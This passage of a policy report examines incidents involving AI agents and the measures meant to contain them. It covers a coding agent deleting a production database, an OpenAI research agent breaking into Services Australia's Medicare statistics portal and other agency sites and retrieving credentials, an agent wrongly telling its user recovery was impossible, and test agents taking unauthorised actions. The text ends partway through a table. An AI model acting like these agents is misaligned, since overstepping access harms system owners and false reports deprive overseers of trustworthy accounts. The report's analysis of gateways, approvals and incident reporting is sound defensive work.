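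A company that installs a gateway must also block the ways around it, for example by limiting which addresses the agent's computer can contact. Railway had already built safer routes for agents, including a connector with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, but the PocketOS agent sent its request directly to Railway's older interface.

Crane also quotes a claim in Cursor's documentation that its guardrails can stop commands that would destroy production environments. Neither Crane nor Railway explains why the guardrails failed to stop this command. When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, it had seen no statement from Cursor.

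Tallam's five-plane architecture is a detailed proposal for a gateway of this kind. One component decides on each request, considering the agent's plan, the chain of people and agents that delegated the task, and what has already happened in the session. Four existing kinds of security system then carry out the decision by controlling network connections, identities, the machines agents run on, and data. Besides allowing or denying a request, the deciding component can reduce the agent's access for the rest of the session, rewrite the request, postpone it, or send it to a person. If a required check fails, the action does not go ahead.

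Checks like these would be impractical if they made every action much slower. According to Tallam, an agent takes between 100 milliseconds and several seconds per action, mostly to run the model and wait for tools.

| Check | Time added per action | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding on the request | About 5 to 15 microseconds on average | Measured in a partial test |
| Network rules | Under 1 millisecond | Estimate |
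| Issuing a short-lived credential | Tens of milliseconds | Estimate |
| Checking the machine | Under 1 millisecond from a stored result; tens to hundreds if done afresh | Estimate |
| Classifying individual records | Possibly seconds | Estimate |

Even at 15 microseconds, the decision would take only 0.015% of a 100-millisecond action. A new credential that took 30 milliseconds would add 30% to the same action, but only 1% to a three-second one. Classifying records could take longer than the action, so Tallam suggests working out in advance which records an agent may see and running the slow check only on those.

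Tallam built and tested only the deciding component, and simulated the agent and the four security systems. The component calculated the delegated authority correctly in all 5,000 randomly generated chains and rejected every attempt to expand it. The tests show that the rules can run quickly and behave as specified. They are much weaker evidence that a complete system would stop a real agent, which might have routes to a database that the simulation did not contain.

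A gateway may also stop agents from finishing legitimate work. Tallam cites results for CaMeL, a related defence that controls where an agent can send data. Agents completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it on AgentDojo, a benchmark that includes email, banking and travel bookings. The protection is worth that drop of seven percentage points for an agent that can move money, but perhaps not for one that only sorts a mailbox.

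### Approval gates and approval fatigue

An approval gate at PocketOS would have given someone the chance to refuse the deletion. Crane argues that vendors should require a confirmation that the agent cannot complete. He suggests typing the name of the volume, or approving by text message or email. Typing the name is a weak check, because an agent that can send a deletion request can usually type a name too. The approval should come through a channel the agent cannot access.

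Who writes the approval request also matters. If the agent really believed it was deleting a staging volume, a request it wrote would have contained the same mistake, and Crane might have approved it. Railway's system was in a better position to describe the volume accurately, for instance by stating that a live service was using it.

The main objection to approval gates is that people approve too many requests without reading them. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day and one in a thousand is dangerous. At ten seconds per request, a reviewer would spend 33 minutes a day and see a dangerous request about once every five days. The reviewer might understandably stop reading, or set the agent to approve everything automatically.

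Tallam calls this rubber-stamping and lists it as an open problem, but does not measure it. A high approval rate would not prove rubber-stamping, since most requests may well deserve approval. A company could test for it better by mixing harmful requests in with ordinary ones and counting how many of the harmful ones reviewers approve at different daily volumes. Until it has run a test like this on its own staff, it has little basis for assuming that an approval step catches most mistakes.

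A first-hand complaint shows why it is not enough to know that a review step exists. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, Railway customer johanstivenrengifo wrote that the integrated agent was supposed to analyse a connection error but deleted a database and its disk. Abdelwahab says that Railway's own agent holds all destructive operations for the user to review. The customer may have approved the change without understanding it, the review step may have failed, or it may not have existed at the time. The post includes no log and received no public reply, so the cause is unclear.

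The best reply to the objection is to require approval for only a few actions, chosen by how serious a mistake would be. In Tallam's example, a coding agent can read code and run tests freely but needs approval to release software to customers. Payments also need approval, because nobody can quietly reverse them. Deleting a production database should need it too. If the reviewer in the earlier example saw only two requests a day, spending five minutes on each would take ten minutes, less than a third of the time spent skimming all 200.

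The list of actions that need approval should be based on their effects, not their names. Tallam gives the example of a support agent that needs approval for large refunds but can issue small credits freely. The agent could pay out the same sum in several credits without triggering the rule. Tallam proposes requiring approval for any action that pays out money, whichever tool the agent uses. But small payments would then need approval too, which brings back some of the requests that cause fatigue. A daily limit on the total paid out might be a reasonable compromise.

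Approval gates also make agents less useful outside working hours. An agent that reaches one at two in the morning has to wait, and the company must either accept the delay or pay someone to be on call.

### Separate environments and backups

PocketOS had separate staging and production environments, but the token worked in both. Separation protects live data only if the agent can't use anything it finds in staging to get into production. Separate accounts with separate credentials would probably have confined the damage to staging data. They cost more to run, and staging needs realistic data that does not expose customers' details. Someone must also move finished changes into production, and an agent that does this needs production access.

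An agent's credentials must not be able to delete backups, because backups are needed when everything else has failed. If PocketOS had kept a recent copy in a separate account, and could have restored it without Railway's help, it would have had a much shorter interruption instead of losing three months of bookings. The interval between backups limits how much data a company can lose, so with daily backups PocketOS would have had to reconstruct at most about a day of bookings. More frequent backups cost more to store, and they can retain personal data that the company has promised to erase.

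Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions is cheaper and reduces the need for approvals, because checking a deletion beforehand is less urgent if someone can undo it. But the delay covers only part of the problem. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer who had erased data inside a database asked for the kind of recovery PocketOS received. The reply was that the two cases were very different, because the PocketOS agent had deleted the whole volume and Railway keeps safeguards against that. An agent that empties a database but leaves the volume in place could therefore cause the same loss without triggering the delay.

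Companies also need to practise restoring their data. Crane did not know that Railway held a recent copy, and Lemkin's agent wrongly told him that recovery was impossible. A rehearsal would have given both men a better idea beforehand of what they could recover. Rehearsals require staff time and a spare environment, but of these measures, only a rehearsal shows a company how long it would be without its data. Knowing that would have helped PocketOS plan for the Saturday morning.

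## Agents that government agencies run themselves

When an agent makes a damaging change, a public agency may have more to repair than PocketOS did. If an agent wrongly cancels someone's benefit, staff can restore the record in minutes, but the person may already have missed a rent payment. The agency may also have lacked the legal power to cancel the benefit.

Least privilege, approval gates and backups work the same way in a tax office as in a software company, but an agency needs a legal power, usually from a statute, for whatever it does to someone. A company can do anything with its records that the law does not forbid. People who dislike a tax office also cannot switch to another, as they could with a car rental firm. An agency must usually give reasons for a decision against someone, offer a way to appeal, and keep the records needed for both.

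Agency managers therefore can't authorise everything they might want an AI agent to do. An agent could follow its instructions, use only its own credential and do what its owner wanted, and still act unlawfully because the statute didn't give the agency that power.

### Who has the power to decide

Statutes typically give a power to an office-holder, such as a minister or tax commissioner, who cannot handle every case personally. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the English Court of Appeal accepted that officials may exercise a minister's powers, partly because the minister answers to Parliament for what they do. That reasoning is hard to extend to software.

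The Australian tax office sent a taxpayer named Pintarich a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive interest on his debt if he paid a lump sum by a certain date. He paid, and the tax office then said it had never decided to waive the interest. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges agreed with the tax office, holding that a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion and that no official had reached the one in the letter. If an AI agent tells someone that a debt is cancelled when no official has decided to cancel it, that person may be unable to enforce the cancellation, at least under similar statutes.

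A legislature can remove this doubt. Australia's social security law lets the head of the responsible department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats those decisions as the head's own. This settles who made the decisions, but they must still follow the rest of the law, and those made under the Robodebt scheme did not.

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that ran between 2015 and 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare. Entitlement depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the software took annual earnings from tax records and spread them evenly across the year. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. The software would assign her A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights, so she would appear to have hidden A$13,000 over the 13 fortnights in which she truthfully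 reported no income. She would then have to disprove the debt, perhaps with payslips from years earlier.

In November 2019, the government conceded in court that such an average could not by itself establish a debt. A judge found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from roughly 433,000 people. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned before the launch the method might not fit the legislation.

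The Robodebt software was not an agent, and it broadly worked as its designers intended. Narrower permissions would not have changed the outcome, and a clerk approving each letter under the same policy would probably have approved most of them. Checking whether a calculation is lawful is harder with an agent, because lawyers can examine a fixed formula once, but an agent that finds a month of earnings missing may devise its own way to fill the gap. An agency therefore needs to specify which calculation methods an agent may use, as well as which records it may open.

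### Canada's guide and its binding directive

Under the Government of Canada guide, departments should consider an agent only if the intended outcomes are clear, the limits on its decisions are explicit, someone is accountable, and staff can test, monitor and manage the risks throughout its use. Robodebt could arguably have met the first two conditions, since its aim was clear and its formula fixed. So the guide's separate instruction to take legal advice early matters at least as much as the four conditions.

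Before building anything, staff should map the process in detail and ask whether an agent is the best way to do the job. They should start with low-risk internal work and, where possible, limit the agent to viewing and drafting. If it has to send a letter or update a record, the department should grant it permission for that step alone. Tests should include hostile documents, because an agent may follow instructions hidden in the text it reads.

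If an agent's action would publish something, spend money or change a record, a person should confirm it first, unless the likely impact is demonstrably low and the action is trivially reversible. Both conditions are needed because an action that is easy to reverse can still do harm. For example, staff can easily reverse a wrong change of address, but if the notice of an appeal hearing has already gone to the wrong house, the person may have missed the hearing.

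The guide also recommends that a department plan how much oversight the agent will need, how to staff it, and how to deal with reviewers' fatigue. If the accountable official leaves, the department should pause the agent, shut it down or formally assign it to someone else. Experts should occasionally do the agent's tasks by hand so that the department can compare the agent's work with theirs. This may also show that the staff themselves need retraining.

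The guide is advisory, but it tells departments to check whether the binding Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies. The directive has been in force since 2019 and covers systems that make administrative decisions about people or help officials make them. It applies to an agent that checks benefit applications and recommends refusals, even if an official signs every letter, but not to one that books meeting rooms.

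Before launching such a system, the department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the result. The assessment is a questionnaire that places the project at one of four levels according to its likely effects. As the directive stood in 2025, systems at the two lower levels could make decisions without a person's direct involvement, but a person had to make the final decision at the two upper levels. Departments also had to tell people about the automation, explain decisions and provide a way to challenge them. If a department assesses an agent as a document checker and later lets it reject applications, the department has to revisit the assessment, because the new power may move the agent to a higher level.

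### What agencies have published about their own agents

Agencies have published very little about how well their agents work. Neither of the two case studies in the Canadian guide names a department, so they are best read as illustrations. In one, an agent scans documents with read-only access and can take only a few actions, such as adding a tag, creating an alert or sending a document for review. Staff pause the agent when it behaves oddly and check its work before sharing anything. The case study gives no error rate, workload or cost.

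In December 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration announced that it was making agent tools available to all its staff for optional use. The tools could help with tasks such as managing meetings, reviewing products before they reach the market, and inspections. The announcement referred to human oversight, but it did not list which records an agent could change or who would approve each kind of change. Its main figure was that more than 70% of staff had used Elsa, an earlier AI assistant, which is a measure of popularity and does not show whether reviews became faster or more accurate.

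The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the federal government, describes a more modest use. In *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, its senior procurement executive, Koses (2026), tells purchasing staff with questions about new rules to upload the text to GSAi, the agency's chatbot, and ask it before emailing a colleague. GSA does not expect to publish marked-up comparisons of the old and new rules, and Koses suggests using AI tools to find the differences. In this use GSAi answers questions and changes nothing, so it is not an agent, and the contracting officer remains responsible for acting on the answer. Koses does not say how often the answers are right.

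### The US rules on using and buying AI

OMB issued two memoranda in April 2025, M-25-21 on how agencies use AI and M-25-22 on how they buy it. The White House (2025) presented them as a way to remove unnecessary restrictions and speed up adoption. M-25-21, which replaced a Biden-era memorandum, is addressed to all executive departments and agencies, including independent regulators.

The strictest requirements in M-25-21 apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, provide human oversight and give people a way to appeal. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that agencies had until April 2026 to comply and can still waive some controls, but must now disclose any waiver publicly.

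The Canadian directive is broader in that it covers systems that only help an official decide, while a US agency could argue that an agent's recommendation was just one factor and not a principal basis for the decision. That argument is less convincing if busy staff accept nearly every recommendation, a tendency the Canadian guide also warns about.

M-25-22 covers what agencies require from suppliers. According to FedManager's *New White House AI Guidance Focuses on American Products, Reviewing Risk*, agencies had 200 days to put in place contract terms on the use of government data and on what the government and the contractor each own. The National Law Review describes a strong preference for American-made AI in both memoranda.

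Both memoranda appear to be in force in December 2026. OMB has not announced a replacement for either, and GSA cited both as current when it drafted contract terms in March. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 2025) added requirements for contracts involving large language models, which most agents run on. That memorandum expires after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

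### The GSA contract clause

MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that GSA's clause on language models, GSAR 552.239-7001, has applied to new GSA solicitations since 19 October 2026. GSA adopted it as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that lasts until GSA withdraws it or writes it into the regulations. Formal rulemaking, with public comment, is still to come. Contracting officers can decide whether to add the clause to existing contracts, so an agent bought earlier may still be running under older terms.

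The clause changed a good deal between the first draft and the final version. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) is the official text of the first draft. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (2026) compares that draft with the June draft. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* and Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) cover the final version.

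| | March draft | June draft | In force since October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | AI capabilities generally | Language models that process government data, with exceptions | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and receives or produces government data |
| Incidents to report within 72 hours | Any confirmed or suspected security incident | Any incident affecting contractors or others that handle government data | Incidents affecting the model that may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data |
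| Subcontractors | Contractor answers for the AI supplier's compliance | Separate terms for four supplier roles | Terms for AI subcontractors that handle government data |
| Government's right to suspend use | Until performance issues are resolved | Until performance issues are resolved | At any time |
| Contractor's liability for decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs, no cap | Capped, percentage left blank | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

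The liability in the last row arises only if the government ends the contract because of the contractor's failings.

A contractor must send daily updates on a security incident until it is resolved, and must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours of actually knowing about it. These duties are better suited to stolen or corrupted data than to an agent that exceeds its scope. If an agent wrongly closes 500 valid claims, the agency can argue that it has damaged the integrity of government records. But bad advice to 500 claimants may leave the data intact, so the contractor may have no security incident to report. An agency buying an agent would benefit from adding its own requirement to report out-of-scope actions.

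The government owns the data it submits and what the model produces from it, and the contractor cannot train models on that data unless the contract expressly allows it. The ownership terms for the agent's records are less favourable to the government. The March draft counted logs as government data, but Mondaq reports that the final clause excludes logs and metadata from the definition of outputs.

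The contractor must still give the agency a summary of any agentic steps the system records. According to MeriTalk, the summary does not have to explain the model's internal reasoning. A summary showing only that the agent opened the file, checked eligibility and closed the claim would be of little use to someone appealing against a refusal. The agency needs to know which facts and which rule led to the refusal, so the contract should require the agent to record them.

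The main contractor remains responsible for implementing the clause, which gives the agency one company to hold responsible, and must use its best efforts to vet AI subcontractors. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that this responsibility can extend to a model the contractor does not control. For example, the contractor has seven days to report a material change that weakens the model's safeguards or performance, but a contractor that rents the model may depend on the developer to tell it about the change. The government's right to suspend use is more straightforward, although it doesn't settle whether a supplier may switch off a government's model.

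### Whether a person must always be involved

Two federal officials disagreed about human oversight of AI at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026. MeriTalk (2026) reports that Ajay Phogat, senior adviser to the chief information officer at Customs and Border Protection (CBP), said a human always has to be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, questioned whether agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He preferred to let the tools do the work and report back, while restricting their privileges and monitoring them continuously.

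The two views may be closer than they sound, since a person can be "in the loop" without approving every step. Neither view works for everything an agency does.

Rojas's view is more persuasive for routine, reversible work. If an agency corrects 10,000 addresses a week and each check takes two minutes, checking them all takes 333 hours, or about nine full-time staff. Checking a random 2% takes less than seven hours. But if the agent gets one address in a hundred wrong, the sample will contain on average two of the week's 100 errors, and in about 13% of weeks it will contain none. Sampling can detect a persistent fault, but it leaves most individual mistakes uncorrected. The agency could reduce the harm by confirming each change with the person at both the old and new addresses, and by having staff check any change made shortly before a hearing or payment.

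Phogat's view is stronger for decisions to refuse a benefit, demand a debt or seize someone's goods at the border. The person can suffer the consequences long before an appeal succeeds, and the law may require an official's judgement. A shortage of staff does not give an agency more legal power. Full review may also take less staff time than it seems, because these decisions are often a small part of the workload. Reviewing 200 refusals a week at half an hour each would take 100 hours, which is the work of fewer than three full-time staff. If the agency can't spare them, it should let the refusals wait or stop using the agent for them. The reviewer also needs the whole file and the authority to disagree. An official who saw only the recommendation would have had little chance of spotting Robodebt's error.

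Approving a benefit is different, because a correct approval gives the applicant what they asked for. Where the statute allows it, an agent could approve simple claims that meet every condition, up to a set amount, and send the rest to an official. A mistaken approval can still harm the applicant, since the agency might demand the money back after they have spent it.

An agent should get a person's approval before disclosing information, because nobody can reliably retrieve a file once it has left the agency. This is a particular concern at CBP, where Phogat wants to keep personal and law-enforcement information from leaving agency networks through AI use.

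In security work, Rojas's field, waiting for approval can be dangerous. If an agent finds at night that an intruder has taken over an office computer, it may be better to disconnect the computer immediately and report afterwards, since staff can reconnect it in the morning. Officials should decide in advance which computers the agent may disconnect, and exclude any that run benefit payments, because disconnecting those could delay money that people need.

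## The Medicare statistics portal and the duty to report incidents

GSA's incident clause binds only companies that supply the US government. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered a website run by Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Services Australia found out 12 weeks later, from an email to an inbox for tips from the public. The agent was not working for Services Australia, so no contract obliged OpenAI to report the incident, and apparently no Australian law did either. OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notifying is currently at their discretion, according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

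In November, Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on those documents, and most of the dates below come from it.

### What the agent reached

OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model it did not intend to release, using research questions that the model was supposed to answer from published statistics. One question was how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the model had difficulty getting the figure and then took unauthorised actions.

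The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics body, and failed. Between about 4am and 5am on 19 June in eastern Australia (still 18 June in California), the agent got into non-public parts of Services Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. It read source code and technical information there, still looking for the spending figure.

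OpenAI says its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's medical records. Australian officials gave a better reason to believe that patients' records were safe. They said the portal holds only aggregate statistics and is separate from the systems that handle individual claims (Anews, *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites*, 2026).

OpenAI's account of what else the agent took has changed. In its email to the agency on 10 September, OpenAI wrote that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. It also said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials. About two weeks later, a spokesperson mentioned only aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency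 in Australia* (2026). In its public apology of 28 September, OpenAI listed credentials among what the agent had retrieved.

The most likely explanation is that OpenAI found more as it kept investigating. The difference matters because a portal that holds only totals can still contain a password to something more sensitive. It is unclear what these credentials gave access to, or whether the agent used any of them.

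### The other Australian agencies

In the same apology, OpenAI named three other organisations. An agent obtained settings and operational logs from the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, but no records of individual crimes. Agents also retrieved settings and survey totals from the Victorian health department's reporting system, and OpenAI said it was unclear how much of that should have been accessible. The material agents downloaded from the Institute of Health and Welfare appears to have been public. OpenAI described a clear break-in only at the Medicare portal, which partly explains why news reports differ on how many agencies were breached.

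OpenAI disclosed another case on 2 October, four days after the apology. ABC News called it the second hack of an Australian government agency. A model had queried the Fire History service of the New South Wales National Parks and Wildlife Service beyond its intended use and gathered summary fire statistics that were not public. OpenAI said the results it had reviewed contained no personal information. The state Premier's Department believes this also happened in June, but OpenAI did not tell officials until 1 October.

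A parliamentary hearing took place in Sydney four days later. By then, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data in at least five federal and state websites. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) adds that the company had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

### Why neither side noticed in June

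The model was running without the full set of safeguards that OpenAI uses in its public products. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and paged staff for an urgent review, which implies that the monitoring it had in June did not. OpenAI found the incident only because the Hugging Face intrusion prompted it to search billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. It has since blocked live internet access in these research environments, so agents there work from stored copies of web pages. If the block holds, this is a more reliable fix than better monitoring, because the agents have no route to anyone else's systems.

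Services Australia apparently did not know about the breach either. At the hearing, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that it might have gone undiscovered without his company's email. After reading the email, the agency's staff spent several days checking whether the weakness was real, which suggests that they had no alert from June to consult.

A 2024 audit by the Australian National Audit Office had found the agency's management of cyber incidents only partly effective. The agency had software to collect security logs and a systematic way of ranking alerts, but it had set no time limits for assessing and escalating them, or for reporting incidents internally or externally. It also had no process for analysing archived logs, so an intrusion that staff missed at the time would have been hard to find later. And it did not test whether it could restore data from its backups,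 so it could not have been sure of recovering files if the agent had deleted them.

Services Australia agreed to all ten recommendations addressed to it. It is unclear whether it had carried them out by June 2026. The auditors assessed the agency's general procedures, so their findings make the failure to notice less surprising but cannot show why it happened.

### From the breach to the public announcement

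| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security and AI safety bodies learn of it | 92 |
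| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it in New York | 97 |

Most of the delay occurred at OpenAI, which took up to 54 days to find the incident and at least 29 more to report it. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, 2026). OpenAI's security team had known about the portal for weeks by then, but it is unclear whether Altman knew.

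Kwon told the inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before informing those affected. That is a reasonable aim, since a mistaken warning can send an agency's staff looking in the wrong place. But at least four weeks of checking had not found the credentials, so the report was still incomplete after the wait. Kwon conceded that it is better to inform people "even with partial information", and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI now promises immediate notification and regular updates.

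Services Australia was responsible for a shorter part of the delay, after the warning arrived. OpenAI described the problem as a "security vulnerability" and sent the email to an address where the public can report weaknesses. The agency's security centre works around the clock, but its staff checked this inbox once a day and did not see the message for almost 36 hours. A weekend then passed before they began testing whether the report was valid. The emails and texts also show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before ministers were ready to.

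### The rapid review and its 18 recommendations

The government commissioned a rapid review in September and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet ran the review with several other bodies, including Services Australia, whose own response was at issue. The government published the recommendations but not the findings. Albanese suggested national security was the reason, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

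Without the findings, outsiders can't tell whether the recommendations address what went wrong. Marles said the report makes clear that Australia has "really good cybersecurity protections in place right now". That is hard to reconcile with the 2024 audit, unless Services Australia has improved a lot since then or he was describing the government as a whole.

Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes recommendation 3, which is that the government should "consider" mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time. The reports would cover misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents caused by agents. There is no deadline yet, and no public definition of what a company would have to report. Ministers do intend to legislate, but some news articles present the recommendations as firmer than they are. Reuters, for example,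 reported that Australia will require AI companies to report breaches.

Under Recommendation 4, the government is to explore ways to encourage prompt reports of incidents and near misses, possibly by extending Australia's existing "limited use" protections. These generally prevent regulators from using what a company voluntarily tells the national cyber authorities about an incident as evidence against it, but regulators can still act on evidence from elsewhere. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news summary compiled partly by AI, goes further and says companies that report in time should get some protection from penalties.

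The case for some protection is that developers can often see incidents that nobody else can. If Services Australia would never have found the breach, a threat of punishment alone would have given OpenAI a reason to keep quiet. The risk is that a company could neglect its safeguards and then escape the consequences by reporting the incident. Limiting how regulators use the report would deal with most of that risk, as long as they could still penalise late reporting and the underlying carelessness.

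Under recommendation 8, officials will look at changes to criminal law, including an offence of failing to prevent harm by a model. Other recommendations apply to the agencies, and HeadTopics lists clearer rules on how quickly they escalate incidents, better response procedures, and disconnecting systems that don't need to be online. Disconnecting systems might prevent some intrusions, although a portal for publishing statistics has to stay online in some form.

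Alongside the recommendations, the government announced a new AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties, including on companies that refuse independent checks of their models. Reuters reported that the regulator would run these checks, but officials told Information Age that the AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, would run them. This may become clearer when the government introduces its legislation in 2027.

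Evaluation would have helped in the Medicare case only if it had covered models still in development, because OpenAI never meant to release this one. The government is considering a duty to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, which might cover such models. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation researcher at the University of Sydney, told The Straits Times that tests should examine the methods agents use as well as whether they achieve their tasks. An agent that broke into a portal and returned the correct spending figure would pass a test that checked only the answer.

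### Reporting duties in California, New York and the EU

California and the EU already have laws that require AI developers to report some incidents, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties, one for AI systems in high-risk uses and one for the most capable general-purpose models.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Would it have covered the portal breach? |
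|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Discovering a "critical safety incident" | 15 days | Probably not |
| New York's RAISE Act | Such developers with annual revenue over $500 million, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Determining that a critical safety incident has occurred | 72 hours | Probably not |
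| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to the authority in the member state where the incident happened | Becoming aware of a "serious incident" | 15 days, or less for deaths and critical infrastructure | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | Becoming aware of a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | Doubtful |

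None of these duties would have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia. Each is a duty to report to an authority in the law's own jurisdiction. That authority may pass the report on, but it does not have to inform the system's owner.

The Medicare incident falls outside SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, so the reporting deadlines do not apply. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model deceiving its own developer to get round controls counts if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Medicare agent injured nobody, and OpenAI has not reported that the agent deceived staff.

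Since the act was amended in 2026, New York's definition has closely followed California's. The bill the legislature originally passed in 2025 came closer to covering the Medicare case, because it listed a model acting on its own initiative as a possible safety incident. But the behaviour also had to be evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, and OpenAI could have argued that a break-in at a statistics portal was not such evidence.

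The duty in Article 73 does not apply because the incident happened outside the EU, answering questions about health spending is not a high-risk use under the act, and the harm was not of a kind the act lists. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (January 2026) criticised the European Commission's draft guidance on the article for assuming that each incident comes from a single system and a single event. This assumption would not have been a problem for the Medicare portal incident, where one agent did the damage, but it would be for the incident in which hundreds of agents entered Hugging Face.

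Article 55 comes closest to requiring a report. Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice accompanying it, as OpenAI has, agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days. But it is debatable whether the entry into the portal was serious enough to qualify, and whether the duty extends to an unreleased model acting in Australia.

If one of these laws had applied and had also required a report to Services Australia, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August under a 72-hour limit or by 27 August under a 15-day limit, counting from 12 August. The agency would have heard 26 or 14 days sooner, which matters when stolen credentials may still work. Even under the 72-hour limit, it would have learned of the breach 57 days after it happened.

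A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident cannot make the company discover it sooner, and may give it a reason not to look. OpenAI told the inquiry about these incidents because it had searched its old runs, which it says cost more than $500,000 a day. A developer that never searched would have had nothing to report and missed no deadline. A reporting law therefore also needs to require developers to monitor their agents and keep the records that make a search possible.

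### Warning the owner of the system

The organisation whose system the agent entered is best placed to limit the damage, because it can change the credentials and check its own logs. Existing data-breach laws don't help much. Australia's scheme, for example, requires organisations that hold personal information to notify people whose information has been exposed. It puts no duty on an outside company whose software caused the breach, and the Medicare case apparently involved no personal information.

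Voluntary guidance has the same gap. On 16 October, the US agencies NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of highly capable agents. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga objects that the document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate such agents, while the organisations that agents broke into were doing neither. Mitiga has a commercial interest in selling protection to those organisations, but the objection is fair.

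A workable rule would separate the warning from the full report. A developer with good reason to think its agent had entered someone else's system would have a day or two to tell the owner which system it was, when it happened and whether any credentials might be exposed. The developer could explain the cause to the regulator later. The warning should also go to a national contact point staffed at all hours, so that it does not depend on how often an agency checks one inbox.

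The main drawback would be false alarms. One company's review led OpenAI to contact more than 100 organisations, and agencies could soon receive more warnings than they can investigate. Many would concern agents that had only downloaded public files, as at the Institute of Health and Welfare. There would be fewer warnings if they were required only when an agent had got past an access control, obtained credentials or non-public data, or changed something. However, the Victorian health department's case shows that it isn't always obvious which data is public.

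Near misses need different treatment because there may be no damage for an owner to repair. In July, agents in tests by the UK AI Security Institute took unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs, as Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* recounts. One tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but its maintainer refused the code. No harm resulted, so a law that counts only deaths, injuries or large losses would not require a report. The article argues for a standard record of each near miss, covering the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how people contained the incident and what effects it had. Regulators could collect these records every few months, as nobody needs to act on them immediately.

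## Logs that show what an agent did

OpenAI could warn Services Australia about the Medicare breach because it still had records of the agent's run. After any such incident, an investigator needs to know which agent acted, for whom, with whose permission, on what information, and with what effect. If the electricity company's agent was sent to correct an address but deleted the customer's older record, including the payment history for her dispute, the investigator would need different records to answer each of these questions.

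| Question | Records that can answer it | What a chat transcript may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | The account it used, and the versions of the harness and model that ran | The account behind each request, and often the versions |
| For whom? | The person or agent that started the session | Earlier links, if one agent instructed another |
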